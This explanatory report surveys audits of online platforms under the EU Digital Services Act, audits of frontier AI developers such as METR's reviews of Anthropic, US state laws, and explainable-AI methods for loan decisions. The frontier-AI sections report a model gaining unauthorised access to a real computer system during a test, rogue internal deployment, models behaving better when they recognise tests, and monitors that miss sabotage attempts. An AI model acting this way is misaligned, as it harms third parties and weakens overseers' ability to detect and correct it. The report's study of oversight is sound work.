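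This is partly due to the Commission's rules, which require auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the company's own benchmarks. The rules also require tests of algorithms only if the auditor has reasonable doubts. Holznagel thinks press reports, research and insider leaks had already given auditors plenty of reason to doubt the platforms' recommender systems. He also wants auditors to commit to an interpretation of the law even if others disagree, because the disagreement would help settle what the law requires. The audit reports did make the benchmarks public, so a regulator or campaigner can now argue that 72 hours is too long.

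EY declined almost entirely to assess algorithms. It wrote of YouTube that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how its algorithmic systems were designed, operated and monitored. It explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. This is an odd reason not to examine an algorithm, since systems that may not work as intended most need an audit.

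These lenient reports nonetheless included 18 negative overall opinions. The overall opinion covers every audited duty, and a negative conclusion on any one of them, however minor, makes it negative. A platform with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of 60 duties would satisfy all of them only about 5% of the time. A platform can therefore fail overall because of a fault in a complaint form, even if its auditor approves its entire assessment of systemic risk. The count of 18 is a very poor measure of how serious the failures were, and comparing platforms requires reading the conclusions duty by duty.

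### Four platforms, three ways of checking

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked compliance with the same legal duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG audited TikTok, and EY audited the other three. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, so the table combines them.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how their feed is chosen | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about every change to the system during the year |
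| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Withheld an opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so did not examine how TikTok determines age |
| Use no sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target advertising | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

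Each of the checks on advertising could miss a violation that another would catch. A keyword filter will stop an advertiser who asks to target people with diabetes, but it won't stop a model from learning to show an advertisement to people who watch videos about insulin. Only a test of who receives the advertisement would detect that.

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that its evidence was incomplete. The other platforms received positive conclusions on similar questions, even where the audit reports gave no figures to support them. A reader who ranked the four platforms by their results might therefore put TikTok last because its auditor was the most candid. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests. With only two audit firms and three companies, they also cannot tell whether differences between the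 audits come from the firm or its client. Neither limitation changes their finding that firms used different tests for the same duty.

They propose that auditors add tests with simulated accounts, and outline one for advertising to minors. Accounts posing as teenagers and young adults with the same interests would use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the teenagers did not receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling them. This rule needs changing, because a test with too few accounts would fail to find a significant difference even if the platform did not profile teenagers, and a platform that profiled teenagers half as much as adults could pass. A better test would compare the teenagers' advertisements with those shown to accounts that have no interests to profile.

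### Why auditors withheld opinions

The four disclaimers on systemic risk all concerned platforms that the Commission was already investigating. The gaps extended beyond systemic risk, and Holznagel lists 14 provisions of the Act on which EY reached no conclusion for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok.

The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the big accounting firms, had recommended this approach in a position paper. The argument is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen, so the auditor cannot know enough to form an opinion. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability. If an auditor approves a platform's conduct and the Commission then finds it illegal, the auditor may face claims or damage to its reputation.

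Holznagel replies that Article 37 has no exemption for duties that a regulator is investigating. A platform's refusal to cooperate might excuse an auditor, but EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves, and none of the auditors relied on it. Confidential information would justify redacting the published report, but not omitting the audit work. Leaving out duties under investigation also removes scrutiny where suspicion is greatest, and Albert points out that the gap could last for years if a platform appeals.

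Limited evidence is a weak reason for an auditor to withhold a conclusion. Every audit opinion rests on the evidence available, and an auditor can state the limits of that evidence, date the opinion and reach a conclusion within those limits. Auditors' worry about liability is more understandable, since the Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk are new and vague. The European Commission could remove much of that worry by stating that an honest opinion may differ from its own.

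AliExpress's first auditor issued a disclaimer, giving no opinion on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced its risks. In July 2026, the Commission fined the company €550 million for failing at both (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A critical audit at the end of 2024 would have warned the company and its customers more than a year and a half earlier.

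### X and its two auditors

X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four accounting firms. FTI reached conclusions even on the duties that the Commission had been investigating since December 2023. In September 2024, X sent the Commission the audit report, in which FTI found that the company had failed to meet parts of its duties on systemic risk.

FTI mainly criticised X for not properly examining how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks, although the Act specifically requires this. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a way of reducing risk, but FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created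 risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These reasons are somewhat convincing where FTI had to interpret a vague duty, as with the policy on reach, but much less so where a document was missing, because X could have supplied it whatever the Commission later decided.

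For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Albert describes the switch as an attempt to press the reset button. X's motive is hard to prove, because companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, and some EU audit rules require rotation to protect independence. But because BDO belongs to the group, it was predictable that it would give no conclusion on those duties. The switch broke no rule, but it left nobody to check whether X had corrected the faults FTI found.

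On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine did not concern systemic risk, which the Commission was still investigating.

Anyone who paid for a subscription to X could get the checkmark, which Twitter had once used to show that it had confirmed a person's identity. Staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. Researchers who applied for data had no success before late January 2024, and by May X had rejected 95.8% of their applications.

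X's advertisement archive is the best place to compare the audit with the Commission's own work. Users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, and then had to wait 200 seconds for a report, even an empty one. The Commission bypassed the delay and received accurate reports in 15 seconds. A French researcher found only 58% of a random sample of 250 advertisements that volunteers had seen on X in the archive. These details come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) and Fabbri's analysis of it. A committee of the US House of Representatives first made the decision public in January 2026. The Commission published it that May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

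FTI had tested the archive too. It found the search results "overly challenging for the average user" and got an error message when it tried to retrieve data automatically. The European Commission quoted both findings against X, but it had already set out its preliminary case in July 2024, more than two months before it received the audit. The Commission had built that case from X's answers to its questions, outside studies, interviews with experts and its own tests, and FTI's report corroborated it. Fabbri notes that researchers without confidential information could have reproduced most of the results.

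### Whether any fine rested on an audit

By the end of 2026 the Commission had fined three platforms a total of €870 million under the Act, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). In the case of X, the audit was at most supporting evidence. The Commission's announcements of the other two fines do not mention an audit.

The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for underestimating how often customers would encounter illegal products. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main evidence, including Temu's own risk assessments, customs data and a mystery shopping exercise. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu and found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. The list is explicitly incomplete, so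 the full decision may cite an audit, but nothing in the announcement suggests the case depended on one.

Temu based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping. An auditor who asked only whether the company had documented its risks could have approved the assessment. The Commission got evidence of what customers received by buying and testing a few dozen chargers, and an auditor could have done the same.

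### The second and third rounds

The second round of reports appeared in late November 2025. Of the 19 providers that had now published twice, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. These reports offered the first chance to see whether platforms had acted on earlier recommendations, but Albert's early review includes no count of how many they carried out. To verify the platforms' own accounts of what they did, the next year's auditor would have to repeat the original test. A disclaimer or a change of auditor can prevent this.

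*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the third-round reports available on 1 December 2026, when some were still unpublished. Most companies now compared their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission had issued in July 2025. Meta said it had fully integrated them. Snapchat had added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. This change followed official guidance on what the law expects, which the first auditors had lacked, and there is no sign that audits caused it. Companies changed what they write about their risks, which may or may not make children safer.

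Pornhub is the clearest case of an audit finding that had no effect. FTI, which audits the site, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refused to introduce age checks across the site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only the Commission or a court can force Pornhub to change.

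FTI's record at both X and Pornhub suggests that the choice of auditor affects the result, but these two platforms may simply comply less well than others. The Commission could test this by paying for a second, independent audit of a few randomly chosen platforms, which would also give every audit firm a reason to be careful.

Tech Policy Press, Scott and Jahangir's outlet, has built a searchable library of the risk assessments, audits and implementation reports. Researchers could use it to trace each recommendation from the audit to the platform's reply and then to the next audit, and so produce the missing count.

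The Commission could also improve the audits. Holznagel suggests that it treat an inadequate audit as a breach of Article 37 by the platform, question the qualifications of auditors who do poor work, or revise its audit rules. The Commission opened a six-week consultation on the whole Act on 4 December 2026, as part of a review due by November 2027. A small change to the rules, requiring auditors to reach a conclusion on duties under investigation, would close the largest gap.

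### ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT has been able to search the web for some years. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

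OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first platforms delivered their audits about a year after their duties began, so ChatGPT's first audit may not arrive until early 2028. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times.

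An auditor of ChatGPT will first have to decide what to examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Act's duties, including the audit, will apply to the search function, but a user who asks about a medicine receives a single answer that may combine web pages with what the model learned in training. If the answer is dangerous, it may be hard to tell whether the search function caused it. Re-performance is also harder than with a list of links. The same question can produce a different answer each time, so the auditor would need to ask it repeatedly and report how often the answer was wrong. If the auditor declined to give any assurance about algorithmic systems, as EY did for YouTube, the audit would cover very little of ChatGPT.

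## Auditing the developers of the most capable AI

A frontier AI audit examines a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit is meant to cover how the developer trains its models, protects them from theft and uses them inside the company. An audit of ChatGPT's search function will reveal little about how OpenAI does these things. The auditor of a frontier developer needs secure access to non-public information. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or insure AI companies, and would gain from more auditing.

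### Why the audit covers the whole company

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic, gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this happened during a cybersecurity test. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models. An auditor who tested only the released version would have missed the incident, which depended on how Anthropic and an outside partner had set up the test.

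Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the combination of software, computing hardware and management, so an auditor who examines only one of these can misjudge the overall risk. A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. If that model helps write code or train its successor, a fault in it can do damage even while the public product passes every test.

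In early 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. By June, METR (2026) considered periodic assessments of a company more promising than assessments of single models at release.

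Security is another reason to audit the developer as well as the product. A model's learned weights are stored in files, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Testing the model's answers does not show who can copy the files or who has the power to delay a release. Brundage and colleagues warn that commercial deadlines can pressure safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model too early. An auditor might discover such pressure from internal records and interviews.

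### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. The levels are meant to help readers tell apart audits that report the same result. For example, two auditors might both find no serious problem, though one spent ten days testing a model and the other spent months inside the company.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
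|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system and some non-public information | Much of what the company says | How that system behaves, provided the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the company as well as its systems | Less of what the company says | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks as it claims |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, because the auditor checks more claims directly | The same, with a better chance of catching subtle errors |
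| AAL-4 | The full range, in enough depth to expose concealment | Nothing that would let a serious deception succeed | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier AI. METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, gives an idea of what such an audit involves. Before its release, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. Its conclusions therefore depended mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

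The paper urges the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon. Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before its staff may use it. At AAL-1, an auditor could repeat the tests on one model and read the developer's account of the others. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the claim with approval records for several models and question the people who signed them. At AAL-3, the auditor might check directly in the company's computer systems when staff began using each model. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had not hidden a model.

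Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot projects. One difficulty is knowing whether the records are complete. Anthropic had this problem when it searched its own records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, so the company discovered the January incident only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR.

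Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, so an auditor reading a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly have found none. The auditor would have to rely on the company's search tools or build others, and would also need to know that no further transcripts existed.

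Secrecy is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues suggest having part of the audit team work on the company's premises and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The summaries may protect secrets, but the auditor then has to verify that they are accurate.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Its previous report had rated the risk "very low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

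Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly. Three are about the models' tendencies. They state that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low. Two are about safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely to prevent a catastrophe in some cases, but only "somewhat likely" to if a model has hidden, general misalignment. The other two are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

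The reason a risk estimate is low affects how long it will hold. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being severely misaligned, a 10% chance of being able to act undetected if it is, and a 20% chance of then getting past the safeguards. If these figures can be multiplied, the risk is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A later model that could certainly act undetected would raise the risk to one in 500, even if its training and safeguards were just as good. If the chance of misalignment were really 10% rather than 1%, the later model's risk would be one in 50.

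Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October, relying solely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which contained material missing from the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

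Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

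One reason to doubt the methods is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. METR (2026) raised this concern in March, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by its models. The August report lists it among its limitations.

In May, METR (2026) had similarly accepted a conclusion without accepting the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

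The October review is good evidence that reading confidential material can change an assessor's opinion. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's models, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from one document written by the company. Anthropic did not use its veto, but the veto still matters because the published results may be more favourable than the unpublished ones, as with New York's hiring audits.

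### Anthropic's response

Anthropic commented on the October review before publication, and METR made small changes to wording and method without altering any conclusion. To show that the review improved Anthropic's monitoring, someone would need to identify a change made in response and then test the monitoring again. The earlier reviews, in March and May, mainly provide evidence of changes to documents. After them, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public reports, which would make the reports more accurate without making the models safer.

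METR's involvement had a clearer effect on the search for security incidents. Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing transcripts for METR. It then notified the affected organisation and searched far more widely. Anthropic might eventually have found the case without METR, but its first search had missed it.

The terms of METR's access also changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised embedded evaluators in September, so the review's publication cannot have prompted the change.

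On 5 November, METR published the results of another assessment with extensive access, an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used internal measurements, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

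In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found the second point much harder to argue.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster. That is a serious reason to withhold details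 about how to speed up AI development, but the redactions still leave readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. ABC News left out this uncertainty in the summary of *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems "twice as quickly as last year".

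### What state laws compel

METR's reviews were voluntary. Several American state measures deal with frontier developers or their auditors, but differ in whom they bind and what they require.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it compels |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
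| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An annual independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to take part | Nothing for other developers, since assessment by a designated body is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Enrolment in a public register |

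California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law, but it also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not require it to hire an auditor. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Because the developer writes the framework, it has a reason to promise only what it can easily do.

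New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the largest. Both states require developers to disclose information, but neither requires an outsider to confirm it.

Illinois will be the first state to require that confirmation. Its law, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, the company will again have chosen the standard it is audited against. A better audit would also assess whether the safeguards are adequate for the company's models, as Jurkovic and colleagues tried to do.

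As introduced in 2025, SB 813 offered certified developers a legal defence against some claims for injury or property damage. This would give them a strong incentive to seek an assessment, but also a reason to choose the most lenient assessor, and an injured person could lose a claim because of a poor assessment. Such a system needs someone to check the assessors and withdraw the designation of careless ones.

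The 2025 text of AB 1405 requires auditors to enrol with a state agency and gives the public a way to report their misconduct. A register would help developers and regulators find auditors and see which ones had received complaints. It would not show which auditors were competent unless enrolment required an examination or a record of good work.

The federal government has so far obtained a promise from companies. Anthropic reports that those signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge can spread a practice quickly, but companies can interpret it loosely, and it gives auditors no right of access.

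### The case for these audits, and the objections

The main argument for frontier audits is that a developer has a commercial interest in concluding that its model is safe enough to release. Outside auditors lack that interest, and may notice faults that a close-knit team has come to overlook. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare their practices and pass on good ones. Brundage and colleagues expect customers and insurers to benefit too, because they could rely on one thorough audit instead of each evaluating the same model.

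There is some evidence that outside testing leads developers to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. In these cases, public bodies with specialist staff tested particular models. The results support using outside testers, but don't show that a private auditor could judge a whole company, or that the company would act on criticism of its management.

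A shortage of auditors could limit these audits. Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A small team can still examine a few important claims well, as the reviews show, but it can't follow everything a large company does. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This may add evaluators, but they may not be fully independent, because Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

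Standards are also unsettled. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to pay for their work. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and a non-profit body to supervise auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. States may wait a long time for agreed standards, but if they require audits immediately, they may get little more than a checklist. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors and officials some time to prepare.

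Gyges argues that METR is not independent of Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. It refuses money from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through the RAND Corporation back to a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. He admits he can't prove the money was meant for METR from the start.

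These ties do not seem to have made METR uncritical, since it has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But nobody knows what a less closely connected reviewer would have written about the same material. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic grants the access and can end it, which gives METR a reason to avoid a serious quarrel even if its staff are honest. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor does not need the bank's permission to stay.

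Audits can also reassure people too much. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of "low" mainly because of what the models could not yet do, but someone who learns only that METR agreed could conclude that the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse when one of its assumptions no longer holds. The rating in the October review would then need reconsidering whenever Anthropic had a substantially more capable model, including one that only its staff could use.

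### What an auditor can do after an adverse finding

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of attempts by AI agents to sabotage its work. An auditor stages 100 harmless imitations of such attempts, and the monitoring catches 60. If the staged attempts are realistic, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

The auditor would normally tell the safety team first, so the team can correct any mistake in the test and begin repairs. A serious fault should also go to the board, because the managers who receive the report may be responsible for it. The auditor can recommend a deadline for the repairs and restrictions until then, such as barring AI agents from the most sensitive systems. When the developer says it has fixed the monitoring, the auditor should stage new attempts, since engineers could have adjusted the monitoring to recognise the original 100.

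If the developer disagrees or does nothing, the auditor can issue a negative opinion and publish it, but only if the contract allows publication. A developer's veto over publication therefore matters much more after a bad result than after a good one. If full publication would help an attacker, the auditor could publish a redacted report and, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, give the complete one to the board and in some cases to a regulator.

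An auditor who has a legal duty or contractual right to inform a regulator can go further. In California, evidence that a developer had broken its published framework could support a claim by the attorney general. But SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to employees, so an outside auditor would be wise to secure the right to report in the contract before starting work. Customers and insurers can also insist on a successful repeat test.

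As a last resort, the auditor can resign and say why, if the contract permits. The developer can then hire a more lenient auditor, as X was free to do after its critical first audit in Europe. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Those terms could require a new auditor to read the previous report and repeat every test the developer failed.

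## Producing an explanation of a decision

A repeat audit can show whether a system has improved, but it doesn't tell people what counted against them when the system turned them down. To give them a reason, a developer can build a model simple enough that reading it explains the decision, or build a complex model and describe it afterwards with a separate method. Researchers call the second kind a post-hoc explanation.

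### One loan application

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 40 points. It adds 20 points for a stable job, 10 for no missed payments, and another 10 for having both. Approval requires 65 points.

| Stable job | No missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 50 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 60 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | Approve |

The applicant in this example has neither, so she scores 40. The lender's rule resembles a scorecard, a simple model that assigns points to each feature. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists credit risk among the uses of scorecards. The bonus makes the lender's rule slightly harder to explain, because a job adds 20 points for someone who has missed payments and 30 for someone who hasn't.

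Anyone who can see the rule can explain the refusal in full. The lender approves only people who have a stable job and no missed payments, so failing either condition is enough for a refusal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests that a lender with hundreds of refusal rules could show an applicant just one that applies to her. Here the lender could truthfully tell her that it refused her because she has no stable job. That reason justifies the decision but is poor advice, because if she found a stable job and applied again, the lender could still refuse her for her missed payments.

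Real credit models can have more inputs and combinations than anyone could list. The post-hoc methods below treat the model as unknown and use trial inputs to find out how it behaves. With the small example, a reader can check the methods' results against the true rule.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. She argues that no explanation can match a complex model perfectly, because one that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its reader can't tell when.

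An approximation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so a rule based on race could approximate a model that predicts reoffending without using race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores. ProPublica's comparison of error rates for Black and white defendants does not depend on that fitted model.

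She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or income, she finds little difference in accuracy between methods. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and her team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. In one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If each input had a 1% chance of being entered incorrectly, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake.

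*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect such results. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, so a readable one may be among them. Rudin therefore proposes banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate a readable one was.

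### The replies to Rudin

Some recent evidence supports her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten kinds of model that used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. After they removed two inputs that reflected an existing diagnosis, a readable model scored 0.843 and the best of the others 0.844.

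The readable model also let them see that sex affected its predictions partly through interactions with age, general health and smoking. By editing the model, they cut the gap between the shares of heart attacks it detected in men and in women from about 13 percentage points to 1. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well and also suits complex models. They could therefore have closed the gap without a readable model, although it helped them find the cause.

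In lending, the results conflict. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05). But in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) found that readable models with only 10 inputs performed comparably to a complex model on data from the lender Lending Club. They chose those inputs by applying a post-hoc method to the complex model, so the two approaches can work together.

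Selbæk and Hammer (2026) give the most direct reply on accuracy in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. On their datasets, complex models averaged an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable model that added up a separate curve for each input. A predictor they built from explanations of the complex models scored 0.895. They conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin, since users can keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly as much from its explanations. However, their readable model could not represent interactions such as the lender's bonus for having both advantages. The readable model in the heart attack study could, so a better readable model might have narrowed the gap.

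Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to produce the most compact models take significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work because she considers a flawed decision about someone's health or liberty worse.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) objects that an explanation need not be exact to be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgments. This is convincing when a doctor uses an explanation to decide how far to trust a tool, but a lender and the person it refuses share fewer interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues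 that where interests conflict, these explanations are too ambiguous for the affected person to contest effectively. That makes Rudin's case stronger for loans than for a doctor's own use. Her weaker proposal seems the better rule for lenders, since the loss of accuracy varies and the proposal would require them to measure it.

### Local approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates a complex model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a particular case. The software makes altered copies of the case and runs each through the complex model. It then fits the simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily, and reports each feature's weight.

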